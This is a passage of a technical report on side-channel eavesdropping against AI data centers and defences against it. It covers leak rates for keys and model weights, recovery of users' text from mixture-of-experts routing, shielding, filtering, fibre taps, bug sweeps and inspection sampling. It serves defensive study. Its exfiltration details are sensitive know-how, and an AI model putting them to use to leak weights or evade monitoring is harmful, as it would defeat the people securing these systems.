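Averaging lets a listener use a signal that would otherwise be too weak, but it can't exceed the channel's capacity. It is also slow. Horvath and colleagues made 2 million recordings for the far-field test in *Kraken*. This is a much bigger problem for someone stealing weights than for someone stealing a key. If every bit took an hour of averaging, a 256-bit key would take 11 days and the 70-billion-weight model 64 million years. Averaging also stops working when the secret changes, so an operator who replaced the key every day would defeat this listener.

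### When part of a secret is enough

A thief can sometimes recover a whole key from a partial leak. Someone who has learned 200 bits of a 256-bit key can find the rest by trying all 2⁵⁶ possibilities, about 7 × 10¹⁶. In 1998 a purpose-built machine broke a cipher with a 56-bit key in less than three days, so a state could easily do this. With only half of the key, the thief would still face 2¹²⁸ possibilities, far too many to try.

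It is less clear how useful part of a model's weights would be, and RAND treats this as an open question. Adnan Siraj Rakin, who studies side channels at Binghamton University, writes on the blog Computer Architecture Today that no existing side channel can recover the weights of large models in a scalable and predictable way. He thinks attackers should aim instead for a model that behaves like the original. Rough details of the weights, such as which are zero, which are negative and how many bits the model uses for each, might help with this.

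A thief could collect only the signs of the weights, which take one bit each. At 5 kilobits per second, collecting all 70 billion would take 162 days instead of three and a half years. The thief would still have to find the sizes of the weights by training, which takes data and computing power. Rakin proposes this approach as a goal for research, and it isn't known how much data or computing power the signs would save in training a large language model.

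A company that adapts an openly available model may have far fewer secret weights. If it adds 10 million weights of 16 bits each, leaking them would take about nine hours at 5 kilobits per second, but nearly 30 years at the rate achieved in *BarraCUDA*.

Designs are the easiest of the three to steal in part. A spy who already knows that a company uses a standard type of language model may want only a few numbers, such as how many layers it has and how wide they are. Passive measurement is one of many ways to get them, and shielding the hardware doesn't prevent some of the others. RAND points out that an engineer can memorize a design and leave with it, and a later RAND study adds that the ideas behind a model can leak through conversations or visible screens.

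### How expert selections reveal text

Users' text is small enough to leak through a fairly slow channel, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct it from a by-product of the computation. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, demonstrated this with gpt-oss-20b, an openly available mixture-of-experts model. In each of its 24 layers, the model sends every token to 4 of 32 experts. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 from 32, so the choices for one token could contain at most

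24 × log₂(35,960) ≈ 363 bits

The model uses some combinations more often than others, and when the researchers measured how often each occurred, the limit fell to 206 bits. That is still far more than the log₂(201,088) ≈ 17.6 bits an attacker needs to identify one of the 201,088 tokens in the model's vocabulary.

The researchers ran 100 million tokens of web text through the model, recorded which experts it chose and trained a second neural network to reconstruct the text from those choices. On new passages of 32 tokens, this network got 91.2% of the tokens right. A simpler version that processed each token separately got 63.1%, so context accounted for much of the accuracy. Replacing some of the recorded choices with random ones lowered the accuracy but didn't prevent reconstruction.

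A text of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, produces at most 206,000 bits of expert choices. That many bits would take 41 seconds to leak at 5 kilobits per second. A trillion-weight model contains nearly 80 million times as many bits.

The experiment covers only the second half of an attack, because Nuriyev and Kulp took the expert choices from the model itself and didn't measure any emissions. They cite earlier work that inferred these choices from a GPU's activity counters, but this requires running software on the machine. They also suggest that if a company puts different experts on different GPUs, a spy may only need to see which GPU is active. They gave their network the choices from all 24 layers and trained it on data from the same model it attacked. To attack a secret model, a spy would need matching pairs of text and recordings, which they might get by sending prompts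 to a public service while recording its emissions.

Batching is probably the biggest obstacle. If 32 unrelated tokens go through a layer together and all experts are equally popular, the chance that a particular expert has nothing to do is

(28 ÷ 32)³² ≈ 1.4%

When a model processes many tokens at once, as it does when reading a prompt or serving many users, nearly every expert is busy, so knowing which ones are active reveals almost nothing. The spy would have to work out which token went to which expert. An answer generated for a single user is much more exposed, but a busy public service rarely handles users one at a time. Most conversations also happen only once, so the spy has no repeated measurements to average.

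Nuriyev and Kulp recommend that operators protect records of expert choices as carefully as the text. They also suggest giving experts extra work to hide which ones are needed, or rearranging them from time to time so that old recordings no longer match. They didn't measure how well these defences work or how much slower the model would run.

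## Shielding, filtering and separation

Physical defences weaken a signal before it reaches a listener, or hide it in noise. They can work very well against the gigahertz emissions of processors if the builders close every gap, but they do almost nothing to hide slow changes in a site's power draw. Experts disagree about whether a company can add these defences to an existing data center, though much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who is spying and how much leakage is acceptable.

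*Background on TEMPEST* (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), a memo from the US Congressional Research Service, lists four methods of protection that the government has used since the Second World War: distance, shielding, filtering, and masking one machine's signal with those of others. The technical limits are not public, so outsiders have to calculate how much protection is enough.

### Distance and controlled zones

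Distance is often the cheapest defence. In open air, keeping a listener 200 meters away instead of 2 cuts the received power by a factor of 10,000, or 40 dB. According to the trade magazine Power Systems Design, most areas that handle secrets are in ordinary buildings, because stray emissions travel poorly and physical security keeps eavesdroppers away.

A controlled zone protects much less against signals that leave along a cable or pipe, because they lose far less strength with distance than radio waves in open air. It also doesn't protect against satellites or people who work inside. The main cost is land, which a rural campus may already have but a tenant in a shared building can't buy. Harris and Harris recommend moving AI research offices away from cities too, but accept that some researchers may refuse to go.

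Jaikaran and Benson think cloud data centers already get some protection from their distance and from the many machines running at once. Having many machines may not protect training, however, because processors that work in step can reinforce one another's signals.

### Why thin steel works, and why gaps matter

A radio wave that hits metal drives currents in it, and these currents cancel the wave as it goes deeper. The skin depth is the distance over which the wave's field falls to 37% of its strength, a loss of 8.7 dB:

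skin depth = √[ρ ÷ (π × f × μ)]

Here ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the frequency and μ describes how strongly the metal responds to magnetic fields. MIRI puts the skin depth of mild steel at about 7 micrometers at 800 megahertz. A sheet 1 millimeter thick is therefore about 140 skin depths thick:

140 × 8.7 dB ≈ 1,200 dB

No receiver could pick up what remains after such a loss, but real enclosures fall far short of this figure because the signal escapes through gaps. MIRI cites tests in which some enclosures designed to NSA 94-106, an American shielding specification, reached 100 dB between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz.

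Doors are a common source of gaps. How much a narrow slot leaks depends mostly on its length, even if it is as thin as paper. By a common engineering rule,

shielding in dB ≈ 20 × log₁₀[wavelength ÷ (2 × length of slot)]

At 1 gigahertz, where the wavelength is 30 centimeters, a door gasket that fails to touch the frame along 1.5 centimeters limits the whole enclosure to about 20 dB of shielding. A 15-centimeter gap leaves almost no protection. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025), a building contractor's guide, therefore recommends compression gaskets, knife-edge seals, and leakage tests at joints, hinges and handles.

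Air also has to get in and out through vents, which builders can cover with a metal honeycomb, a bundle of narrow tubes. A tube blocks radio waves if its width is well below half a wavelength, and it weakens them by roughly 27 dB for each length equal to its width. Cells 5 millimeters wide and 25 millimeters deep would weaken a 1-gigahertz signal by about 135 dB. The honeycomb also resists airflow, so the fans must work harder. An ordinary wire through one of the tubes defeats the shielding, because the wire carries the signal across.

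Steel is far less effective at low frequencies. At 1 hertz its skin depth is over a centimeter, so a thin sheet hardly weakens a magnetic field. MIRI cites an experiment in which fields below 200 hertz passed through a centimeter of copper with little change, while those at 100 kilohertz disappeared. The magnetic covert channel in *ODINI* carried 40 bits per second through a metal cage to a sensor 1.5 meters away. Distance is a better defence here, because magnetic fields weaken quickly away from their source.

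MIRI estimates that the raw steel to enclose eight racks would cost $310 to $445, and expects cutting and assembling it to cost more than the steel.

### Filters and the one-hertz rhythm

A power cable that enters an enclosure can also carry signals out. A low-pass filter blocks frequencies above a chosen limit and lets the mains current through. If the cables on either side of the filter run close together, a signal can pass directly between them and bypass the filter, so the filter must be placed at the enclosure boundary, where the shield separates its two ends.

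Filters sold for TEMPEST protection effectively block signals above their cutoff frequency, but they usually let through signals of up to several thousand hertz. MIRI explains that a cutoff below about ten times the mains frequency would waste too much power. If a filter leaves 10 kilohertz of bandwidth open and the signal is as strong as the noise, each cable could carry up to 10,000 bits per second. MIRI counts 64 power cables for eight racks, which makes 640,000 bits per second. A filter alone therefore doesn't prevent leaks through the power cables, although only a hidden transmitter could approach that rate.

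The training cadence is far below any practical filter's limit. Suppose a site's draw rises and falls once a second by a fraction *m* of its average. On a 60-hertz supply, the current follows

(1 + m cos 2πt) × cos(2π × 60t) = cos(2π × 60t) + (m ÷ 2) cos(2π × 59t) + (m ÷ 2) cos(2π × 61t)

The cadence therefore appears in the cable as two weaker currents at 59 and 61 hertz, close to the mains frequency of 60 hertz. A filter that passes the mains current will pass these too. Even a perfect filter couldn't remove them on its own, because the servers need more energy at some moments than at others. Something would have to store the difference, as the batteries and capacitors used for power smoothing do.

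Filters also waste some power. A 1% loss on a 100-kilowatt rack produces a kilowatt of extra heat. Filters may be the most expensive part of an enclosure, but MIRI couldn't determine their cost in mass production because manufacturers currently make most of them by hand, to order.

### Red/black separation and fibre

A low-pass filter is useless on a fast data cable, because it would block the data as well as the leak. The alternative is to keep red equipment, which handles secrets in readable form, apart from black equipment, which handles only encrypted or harmless data. At the French embassy in 1960, plaintext had leaked from red equipment into a black cable, the telex line.

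In a training facility, the GPUs and any unencrypted back-end network are red, while the encrypted links to other sites are black. Maintenance systems are harder to classify. Harris and Harris describe the baseboard management controller, a small chip in each server that monitors temperature, voltage and power even when the server is off. Its readings can reveal when a training run starts and stops, so it makes sense to treat the network that collects them as red.

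Separation takes up floor space and often requires duplicate equipment. It is hard to achieve inside a rack, where everything is centimeters apart. It also does not stop radio waves that travel directly from red equipment to a listener's antenna.

Optical fibre helps because glass doesn't pick up stray electrical signals or conduct them out of the room. The US military's Unified Facilities Guide Specifications allow fibre to carry data through a shield without a filter, using a narrow metal tube of the kind described above. Any metal armour or strengthening wire in the cable has to stop at the shield.

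Fibre still needs protection against taps. Someone who sends laser pulses down a fibre and measures the reflections can also use it as a vibration sensor kilometres long, a weakness that copper mostly lacks. MIRI notes that commercial instruments can track vibrations up to 50 kilohertz. The technique is active, so a purely passive listener can't use it.

To prevent this, trusted equipment at the boundary could convert the light to an electrical signal and back, so that no light passes straight through. Eight racks that only answer users' requests would need a handful of optical transceivers, which cost hundreds of dollars each. Training would need hundreds of transceivers, because so much traffic runs between groups of racks.

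### Sound and vibration

A metal enclosure also blocks ultrasound well. Most of the sound bounces off the surface, and MIRI estimates a loss of about 88 dB through a single panel. Each right-angle bend in an air duct removes another 15 to 25 dB. Low hums get through much more easily. By a standard rule based on the panel's weight, a 1-millimeter steel sheet weakens a 200-hertz hum by only about 17 dB. Thicker walls block more of the hum, but they don't reduce noise from cooling fans outside the building.

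Vibrations can also travel through floors and through racks that touch. Flexible mounts and an air gap between racks interrupt them fairly cheaply.

The coolant is harder to deal with because the pipes and the liquid can both carry ultrasound, and the liquid also conducts electricity. MIRI estimates that a hidden transmitter could send hundreds of kilobits per second as a voltage through treated cooling water. It suggests grounding the pipes and the water, and breaking the continuous column of water by letting it fall through air inside a transparent tank. This should work in principle, but it would substantially change a sealed, pressurized cooling system. The operator would need extra pumps and would have to keep dirt and air bubbles out of the narrow channels that cool the chips.

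### Added noise

A defender can also transmit random radio noise. A metal enclosure around the transmitter keeps most of the noise from disturbing Wi-Fi and other radio users outside. MIRI thinks a jammer could be orders of magnitude stronger than the racks' own emissions without harming the electronics, but it does not resolve the legal questions.

The noise has to be unpredictable, or a listener could subtract it. The defender knows the noise and can subtract it to search for hidden transmitters. Ordinary radios have reduced their own known noise by 39 dB this way. MIRI expects the same technique to limit each power cable to tens of bits per second. That would be a large improvement over the filter alone, but it wouldn't remove a megawatt swing in the load.

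An eavesdropper who records for long enough can average out added noise if the signal repeats. One with several antennas might also be able to separate the noise from the processors' emissions if they come from different directions. A shielded enclosure has neither weakness, so noise is better as an addition to shielding than as a replacement.

### Holding a gigahertz to a kilobit

Suppose that a defender wants to ensure that a radio band 1 gigahertz wide can't carry more than 1,000 bits per second. Solving the Shannon–Hartley formula for the signal-to-noise ratio gives

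S ÷ N = 2^(C ÷ B) − 1 = 2^(1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000) − 1 ≈ 6.9 × 10⁻⁷

10 × log₁₀(6.9 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ −62 dB

The noise must be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. If a listener close to the racks would have a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB without any defences, the defender must reduce it by 82 dB. Keeping the listener ten times as far away provides 20 dB, leaving 62 dB for the enclosure.

A single 1.5-centimeter slot in the door would ruin this plan. With the enclosure down to 20 dB, the signal-to-noise ratio would be −20 dB:

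1,000,000,000 × log₂(1.01) ≈ 14 million bits per second

If a jammer inside the enclosure is used to make up the difference, its decibels don't simply add to those of the shielding. The noise weakens on its way out just as the signal does, so an outside listener receives the two in the same proportion as inside. MIRI's formula adds the benefits of shielding and noise together. This is right for a receiver hidden in a neighboring rack, if the signal has to cross a metal sheet and the noise doesn't, but it is too optimistic for a listener outside the enclosure. Against that listener, either the jammer has to be about 62 dB stronger than the emissions, or the metal and the distance have to weaken the signal enough without the jammer's help.

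A limit of 1,000 bits per second also doesn't protect keys, because a 256-bit key could leak in a quarter of a second. In the same example, a 100 dB enclosure would reduce the limit to 0.14 bits per second, but a key could still leak in half an hour. To guarantee that leaking a key takes at least a day, the signal-to-noise ratio would have to be −117 dB.

These limits apply to an ideal transmitter that sends only the secret. Accidental emissions should carry far less useful information, so a much weaker enclosure may be enough against a passive listener. Determining how much weaker requires measurements of real AI racks.

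### How governments build secure rooms

The US government protects its most sensitive intelligence in rooms called Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, or SCIFs. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) sets the rules for SCIFs, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) explains how to build them.

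A standard wall has three layers of gypsum board, each about 16 millimeters thick, on metal or wooden studs. Builders fill the gap with sound-absorbing material and seal the top and bottom. This is meant to muffle conversations, so a room where staff lock everything away and never discuss secrets doesn't need it.

A government TEMPEST specialist reviews the plans and can order radio shielding if emissions would be too strong at the edge of the area the operator controls. In one wall design, builders put foil between the plywood and the gypsum board. Electricity should enter the room at a single point, and pipes and cables for other rooms normally may not pass through it. The specialist can also recommend grounding metal pipes or interrupting them with a non-conducting section.

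Some ICD 705 rules are meant to stop intruders. Air ducts with an opening larger than 96 square inches (620 square centimeters) generally need steel bars, which can be six inches apart. A person can't get through, but the gaps are about half a wavelength at 1 gigahertz, so the bars would hardly weaken a signal at that frequency. According to In Compliance Magazine, construction under ICD 705 falls short of the radio shielding that NSA 94-106 requires. A data hall advertised as SCIF-standard may therefore offer much less protection from radio eavesdropping than customers expect.

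Accounts conflict on how the rules have recently changed. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) write in *Leasing SCIF Space*, a law firm's client alert, that a 2025 update requires radio shielding in walls, ceilings and doors, and that many existing SCIFs will need a complete rebuild. DAVIS Construction gives a minimum of 40 dB from 10 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. But the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) describes a January 2025 memorandum that gives all SCIFs until the end of 2028 to meet ICD 705, and doesn't mention a new shielding rule. The 40 dB minimum is also absent from the 2020 specification's rules for walls, so it is best treated as unconfirmed.

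Even a SCIF used as an office costs several times as much as ordinary office space, according to the Security Industry Association's article, written by a security manager at Honeywell Aerospace. Stolley and colleagues add that official approval typically takes 12 to 18 months.

### What changes at 100 kilowatts

Ten people with computers give off perhaps 3 kilowatts of heat, which an ordinary ventilation duct can remove. A single AI rack gives off more than 100. If air had to carry away 100 kilowatts and warmed by 15 degrees on the way, the rack would need

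100,000 watts ÷ (1,200 joules per cubic meter per degree × 15 degrees) ≈ 5.6 cubic meters per second

At 3 meters per second, this airflow needs an opening of nearly 2 square meters, 30 times the size at which ICD 705 requires bars. Water that warms by 10 degrees can remove the same heat at 2.4 liters per second, through a pipe about 5 centimeters wide. Liquid cooling therefore makes a rack much easier to shield, although the pipes need the precautions described above and some equipment still needs air cooling.

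The number of cables is another problem. A SCIF should have one entry point for electricity, but MIRI's eight racks have 64 power cables and may have hundreds of fibres. Each cable or fibre needs a filter or a properly built tube.

Technicians also have to enter the enclosure to make repairs. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, eight racks with 576 GPUs in total would have an unexpected interruption about every three and a half days. Not every failure needs a technician, but frequent visits would wear out the door seals, and the enclosure wouldn't protect anything while the door was open. An operator would have to test the enclosure regularly, for example by transmitting a signal inside it and measuring how much gets out.

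Builders have less experience with shielding on this scale. NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2001), a US Navy guide specification, covers only enclosures smaller than 50 square meters, which could hold eight racks but not a whole data hall. MIRI accepts that reaching 100 dB of attenuation around AI racks would be complicated, so it proposes a cheaper enclosure supplemented by noise and inspections.

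### The cost of a retrofit

In May 2026, MIRI's technical governance team estimated that the parts for such a system would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks. At $4 million per rack, that is about 0.1 to 0.5% of the racks' price. A site with 83,000 GPUs in racks of 72 would need 144 of these systems, or roughly $5 million to $22 million in parts.

The estimate assumes mass production for AI clusters worldwide, so the first company to try this would pay considerably more. It leaves out guards and inspections, and taking apart ten racks to look for hidden devices could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. It probably also leaves out converting every optical link for training, which MIRI puts at a single-digit percentage of the servers' cost. Even 1% would be $320,000 for eight racks. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and MIRI recommends that someone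 build a prototype and try to defeat it.

Harris and Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, take the opposite view. They write that a company can't retrofit existing facilities to meet appropriate TEMPEST standards, because designers have to plan from the start for defences such as controlled zones and the distance between ventilation ducts and sensitive equipment. Edouard Harris told Perrigo at TIME that dozens of data centers could end up as "stranded assets". But the two positions concern different problems.

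| | MIRI | Harris and Harris |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | The site's own operator, who may hide transmitters in the servers | A leading foreign intelligence service |
| Purpose of the defence | To catch cheating on an AI agreement | To prevent the theft of weights and other secrets |
| Acceptable leak | A few kilobits per second | No stated figure, but far less if keys are to stay safe |
| Effect of one failure | The operator may still get caught later | The secret is gone |

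MIRI assumes an adversary who will cheat only if there is little risk of getting caught, so every extra sensor or surprise inspection helps, even an imperfect one. But a foreign intelligence service may not mind if the company discovers the theft afterwards, and a slow channel would be enough to steal a key. MIRI's design could therefore meet its own goal and still fail completely at the one Harris and Harris set.

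In one respect, though, MIRI's adversary is harder to stop than a passive spy, who has only accidental emissions to exploit. It controls the hardware and can install a transmitter designed to get past the defences. An enclosure that limited such a transmitter to kilobits per second would probably make direct theft of a large model's weights by radio hopeless. This is a good reason to think a retrofit could be worthwhile even if it didn't meet the full government standard.

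Harris and Harris are more convincing about the building as a whole. A company can put steel around eight racks, but it can't easily move a public road or take over the neighbor's half of a shared building. Stolley and colleagues' warning that retrofitting a SCIF may cost more than rebuilding it supports this view, although it concerns offices. But the public version of Harris and Harris's report contains no cost comparison or test of a shielded AI rack, so it doesn't show that a retrofit is impossible. Harris and Harris also concede that urgent retrofits may be unavoidable if the government recognizes the need for security too late to build new sites.

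For finished models, a new building may be the simpler choice. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes small, purpose-built designs with fixed software, few connections and little physical access, and concludes that companies could build them now with proven technology. Training needs far more machines and more frequent changes, so these restrictions would be much harder to accept. A company that must keep an existing training site could start by moving the servers that store its master keys into a small, tightly shielded room. Those servers need little power and cooling, so shielding them avoids most of the difficulties of shielding a GPU rack. The GPUs would still need temporary keys to decrypt the weights, but the operator could replace these often.

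## Finding listeners and taps

A receiver outside the fence doesn't have to transmit, so an operator may never find it. Searches work better against devices planted in the building or attached to a cable, but even these can go unnoticed for years. The operator can still measure the site's own emissions to learn what an outside listener could receive.

### Looking for a receiver

Most radio receivers give off a very weak signal. They contain a local oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave for tuning, and a little of this wave leaks out through the antenna. *On the Detection of Passive Eavesdroppers in the MIMO Wiretap Channel* (2013) puts the leak at between a trillionth and a hundred-millionth of a watt per antenna. A method called Ghostbuster can detect the leak by cancelling stronger transmissions, but only within 5 meters, according to the survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious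 Exploitation* (2025). A later technique defeats Ghostbuster by shifting the leak's frequency.

At 200 meters, the leak would be 32 dB weaker than at 5 meters, and the searcher would have to distinguish it from the leaks of every other radio in the area. A defender can also transmit a signal that makes a receiver's circuits leak, an active method that *SoK* (2022) reviews. Neither approach would reveal a satellite or someone reading a utility's records.

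### Measuring what leaks out

An operator testing for leaks has a big advantage over a spy because the operator decides what the processors do. The operator can run a short test program repeatedly, record the emissions at the fence and average the recordings. In the earlier example of an enclosure that holds a leak to 1,000 bits per second, the noise had to be 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. Averaging 1.4 million repeats would make the signal as strong as the remaining noise. If the test pattern repeats 1,000 times a second, this takes 23 minutes. A spy who recorded one training step a second would need 16 days, and the steps wouldn't be identical.

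If the operator finds nothing, the result applies only to the places and frequencies it tested. A spy may have a better antenna than the operator, so the operator needs a safety margin. It also has to test the cables and pipes that leave the building and repeat the measurements after installing new hardware.

A simpler test is to put a transmitter inside the enclosure. The strong signal makes a worn door seal easy to find, but the test shows only how well the enclosure blocks radio waves. To know what a listener would receive, the operator must also measure how strongly the processors emit.

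STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026) says the US government requires an assessment by a certified specialist for some classified work. A private company can't compare its results with the government's secret limits, so it has to decide how much leakage to accept. Its measurements would still be valuable, since nobody has published any from a training hall. But the company has good reason to keep them private, because a spy could use them to work out where to listen.

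### Sweeps for planted devices

A technical surveillance countermeasures survey, or sweep, is a search for hidden devices and for weaknesses that would help someone plant one. It includes visual, electronic and physical examinations inside and outside the building, according to Open Security Architecture's *RA-06 Technical Surveillance Countermeasures Survey*. FCDO Services' *Technical Surveillance Countermeasures (TSCM)* describes how the British government's sweep teams also check whether staff follow rules such as leaving mobile phones outside.

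Sweeps of the US embassy in Moscow missed the bugs in its typewriters for about eight years. Maneki (2012) explains in *Learning from the Enemy*, a history published by the NSA, that much of the American search equipment dated from the 1950s and couldn't register the bugs' short bursts of radio. The Soviets could also turn the bugs off by remote control during an inspection, and they hid the signals among those of television stations. Newer equipment might have caught a burst, but only with luck. In 1978 inspectors found an antenna in the embassy's chimney, but nobody worked out what it was for. The successful search began in 1984, after a friendly government found a bug in its own embassy and warned the Americans.

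A device can evade a periodic sweep through timing alone. If it transmits for one second a day at a random time, a four-hour sweep that covers every frequency has only a one in six chance of catching it, and no chance if the spy can switch the device off during sweeps.

A nonlinear junction detector can find a device that isn't transmitting. It sends out a radio signal and picks up echoes at multiples of the signal's frequency, which electronic components produce even when they are off. It is useful for searching walls, floors and furniture, but every server in a data hall would also set it off. The Soviets had anticipated this tool too, and their bugs filtered out the echoes.

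A planted device that contains a processor and memory also leaks its clock signal. *SpyDir* (2026) uses this leak to find the direction of hidden cameras and similar devices. GPUs leak the same kind of signal, which lets a spy follow their work, so thousands of running servers would probably drown out the device's signal. A search before the servers are switched on should work better.

### Continuous radio monitoring

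Permanent receivers inside the building can catch occasional bursts that a sweep would miss. They compare the signals they pick up with a list of approved transmitters and raise an alarm when an unlisted one appears. This is easier in a shielded room, because few outside signals get in. If the room also has a jammer, the operator can pause it briefly to listen, a technique the military calls "look-through".

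Cloud companies have begun to adopt such systems. Bastille's *AI Data Centers & The New Security Landscape* announces that Oracle will use Bastille's sensors across Oracle's AI data centers. Bastille also describes an unauthorized cellular hotspot in a server rack that sent data in short bursts. The anecdote comes from a seller, but it describes the kind of device that continuous monitoring should catch. *Radio Frequency Signal*, from the US national laboratory PNNL, calls for better tools to analyze radio signals in real time.

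Radio monitoring finds only devices that transmit by radio. It would miss a recorder that a technician collects by hand, or a tap that sends its data down a cable.

### Watching a fibre

The simplest check for a fibre tap is to compare the power at both ends, but a tap that takes 1% of the light causes a loss of only 0.04 dB, which is easy to mistake for normal drift. To locate a disturbance, the operator can send a short pulse down the fibre and time the reflections. Light travels about 200 meters per microsecond in glass, so for a reflection that returns after 100 microseconds:

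distance = 200 × 100 ÷ 2 = 10,000 meters

Bending a fibre also changes the light's polarization, the direction in which its waves vibrate. Many modern optical receivers already measure this, so a company may need only new software to detect taps this way. *Variational Autoencoder Domain Adaptation for Cross-System Generalization in ML-Based SOP Monitoring* (Sadighi, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on a 21-kilometer unused fibre and a 63.4-kilometer ring in Dublin's working network. The classifier labelled the fibre as undisturbed, tapped or gently bent.

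The main difficulty was getting a classifier trained on one cable to work on another. In earlier work, a classifier trained on the first link was right only 9% of the time on the second, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The researchers then trained part of the system on recordings from both links, so that it learned what the same disturbance had in common on each. Using labelled examples only from the first link, the classifier's accuracy on the second rose to 95.3%. In the opposite direction, accuracy rose to 73.5%.

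These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. The researchers recorded each condition on each link in a single 20-minute session, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize the session. It also classifies each quarter-second separately. If it misclassified an undisturbed fibre 4.7% of the time, it would raise about 16,000 false alarms a day, so an operator would have to wait for a long run of alarms before sending anyone out.

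Waiting gives the spy more time to record. Adhikari and Nötzel (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Eavesdropper Detection in Optical Fiber via Stimulated Brillouin Scattering*, calculated the limits of a method that sends two beams of light through the fibre in opposite directions and measures how they interact with tiny sound waves in the glass. The smallest tap it can detect follows

smallest detectable share of the light ∝ 1 ÷ √(number of probes × energy per probe)

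A tap that is ten times weaker therefore takes 100 times as many probes to find. Suppose a system needs 2 seconds to detect a tap that takes 1% of the light. It would need 200 seconds to detect one that takes 0.1%, but a trillion-weight model can cross a 100-gigabit link in 160 seconds, before the tap is found. Reading such faint light is not easy, but encryption is the more dependable protection.

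All these methods work by detecting changes, so a tap already in place when monitoring began would look normal. A splitter that a telephone company installed in its own building would also look normal.

### Seals and X-rays

A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened a server, though it doesn't stop them from doing so. MIRI describes a modern version made of clear resin with reflective particles that settle in a random pattern. An inspector photographs the pattern and later checks the seal against the photograph. To hide a break in the resin, a thief would have to reproduce the position of every particle.

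The NSA used several kinds of seal in 1984, when it replaced about ten tons of electronic equipment at the Moscow embassy. Maneki writes that staff coated components with a material that would show tampering and packed the equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets couldn't copy. The staples in the burlap wrapping had microscopic marks, and light sensors in the trailers recorded any opening of the door. The Soviets had probably installed the typewriter bugs while their customs service was holding the machines, and a skilled technician needed only half an hour to install each one.

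Seals can't reveal changes made before the seals were applied. They are also awkward in a training hall, where technicians open servers regularly and someone has to check and replace the seal each time.

X-rays can reveal changes made earlier. An inspector compares an X-ray of the component with one of a part known to be genuine. The electronics industry already uses this method to find counterfeit parts, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for critical hardware. The comparison fails if the spy has altered the reference part too, for example by changing the design at the factory.

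Finding bugs also requires patience and a thorough search. In 1978 a technician X-rayed some of the embassy's typewriters but checked only the electrical parts where a bug would draw power. The bugs in use then ran on batteries, so the technician missed them. The 1984 search took about 25 people and more than 10,000 sheets of film. One evening in July, a technician noticed an extra coil on a power switch and X-rayed the whole typewriter. The next morning, the engineers still argued over whether they had found a bug, because some models had memory circuits that could have explained the image.

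### How many devices to inspect

A company can't take apart every server, so it has to choose a sample. If a fraction *p* of the devices has been altered and inspectors examine *n* of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that a spy has altered 5% of the racks and the company inspects 60:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If the spy has altered only one device in 10,000, the same effort finds almost nothing:

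1 − 0.9999⁶⁰ ≈ 0.6%

Reaching 95% in the second case would take about 30,000 inspections. The formula assumes many more devices than inspections. If the site had exactly 10,000 devices and one was altered, the company would have to inspect 9,500 of them.

The formula also assumes that an inspection never misses an altered device. If inspectors recognize only half of them, the chance in the first case falls from 95% to 78%. Six of the 44 typewriters that the NSA shipped home from the Moscow embassy contained bugs. Fully X-raying a random 20 would have found at least one of the six about 98% of the time, so sample size was not the problem there.

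Random sampling therefore works much better against widespread cheating than against a spy, who may need only one altered server. A company would do better to examine every machine that stores its master keys, since there are few of them, and sample the rest.

Taking 60 racks apart completely could also ruin $240 million of hardware. MIRI expects inspectors to check most of a site from the outside and open far fewer servers. Opening a server should reveal an undeclared hard drive or a tap on the memory bus, but it might not reveal a change inside a chip.

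### Drones, vehicles and neighbors

Guards and cameras are most useful against listeners who have to stay nearby for a long time, such as a spy who needs to average a weak signal for days. It makes sense to look for vehicles that keep returning and for unfamiliar boxes near the fence. A receiver in a neighbor's building would be much harder to notice.

Drones are difficult to keep away by legal means. In 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed a process for restricting drone flights over critical infrastructure (Ryan, *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). The restrictions would generally reach up to 400 feet and could not extend beyond the facility's property line (sUAS News, *No-Fly Zones for Drones*, 2026). A drone could therefore still photograph the cooling equipment from just outside the boundary.

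The US government can review some foreign land purchases through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). CFIUS's real estate powers cover land in or near certain ports, airports, military installations and other sensitive government property, according to Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* and Haynes Boone's *CFIUS Expands Its Coverage of Foreign Investments in US Real Estate*. The rules name the military sites and cover land within 1 mile of some and 100 miles of others, according to the National Law Review.

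Private data centers are not among the protected sites. A foreign buyer could normally purchase the land across the road from a data center without a CFIUS review, unless a listed site were close enough. A 100-mile radius covers more than 31,000 square miles, so some AI facilities probably get this protection by accident.

CFIUS does treat data centers as sensitive in other ways. It can review certain foreign investments in companies that handle critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive data, and ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns* advises data center developers to take this into account. It can also act when the data center itself might be the listening post, as with the Chinese-owned cryptocurrency mine in Wyoming, which Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) cites as an example of a forced sale.

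Even where the rules apply, buyers don't have to report a land purchase. CFIUS received only two notices and three shorter declarations about real estate in 2023, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *Treasury Expands CFIUS's Real Estate Jurisdiction* (2024). It can investigate after a sale, but it has to learn of the sale first. Dechert reports that US investment policy now calls for the government to consider wider powers over land near "sensitive facilities". A future rule could include AI sites, but it would do little against a spy who rented a nearby office through a local citizen.

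## Security standards and present practice

American AI companies don't seem to face any rule requiring them to protect training facilities against passive collection, unless they do classified work. They can choose among several sets of recommendations, the strictest of which cover stray emissions. But the most detailed of these is a first draft that leaves important questions open. Outsiders can rarely tell which measures a company has taken.

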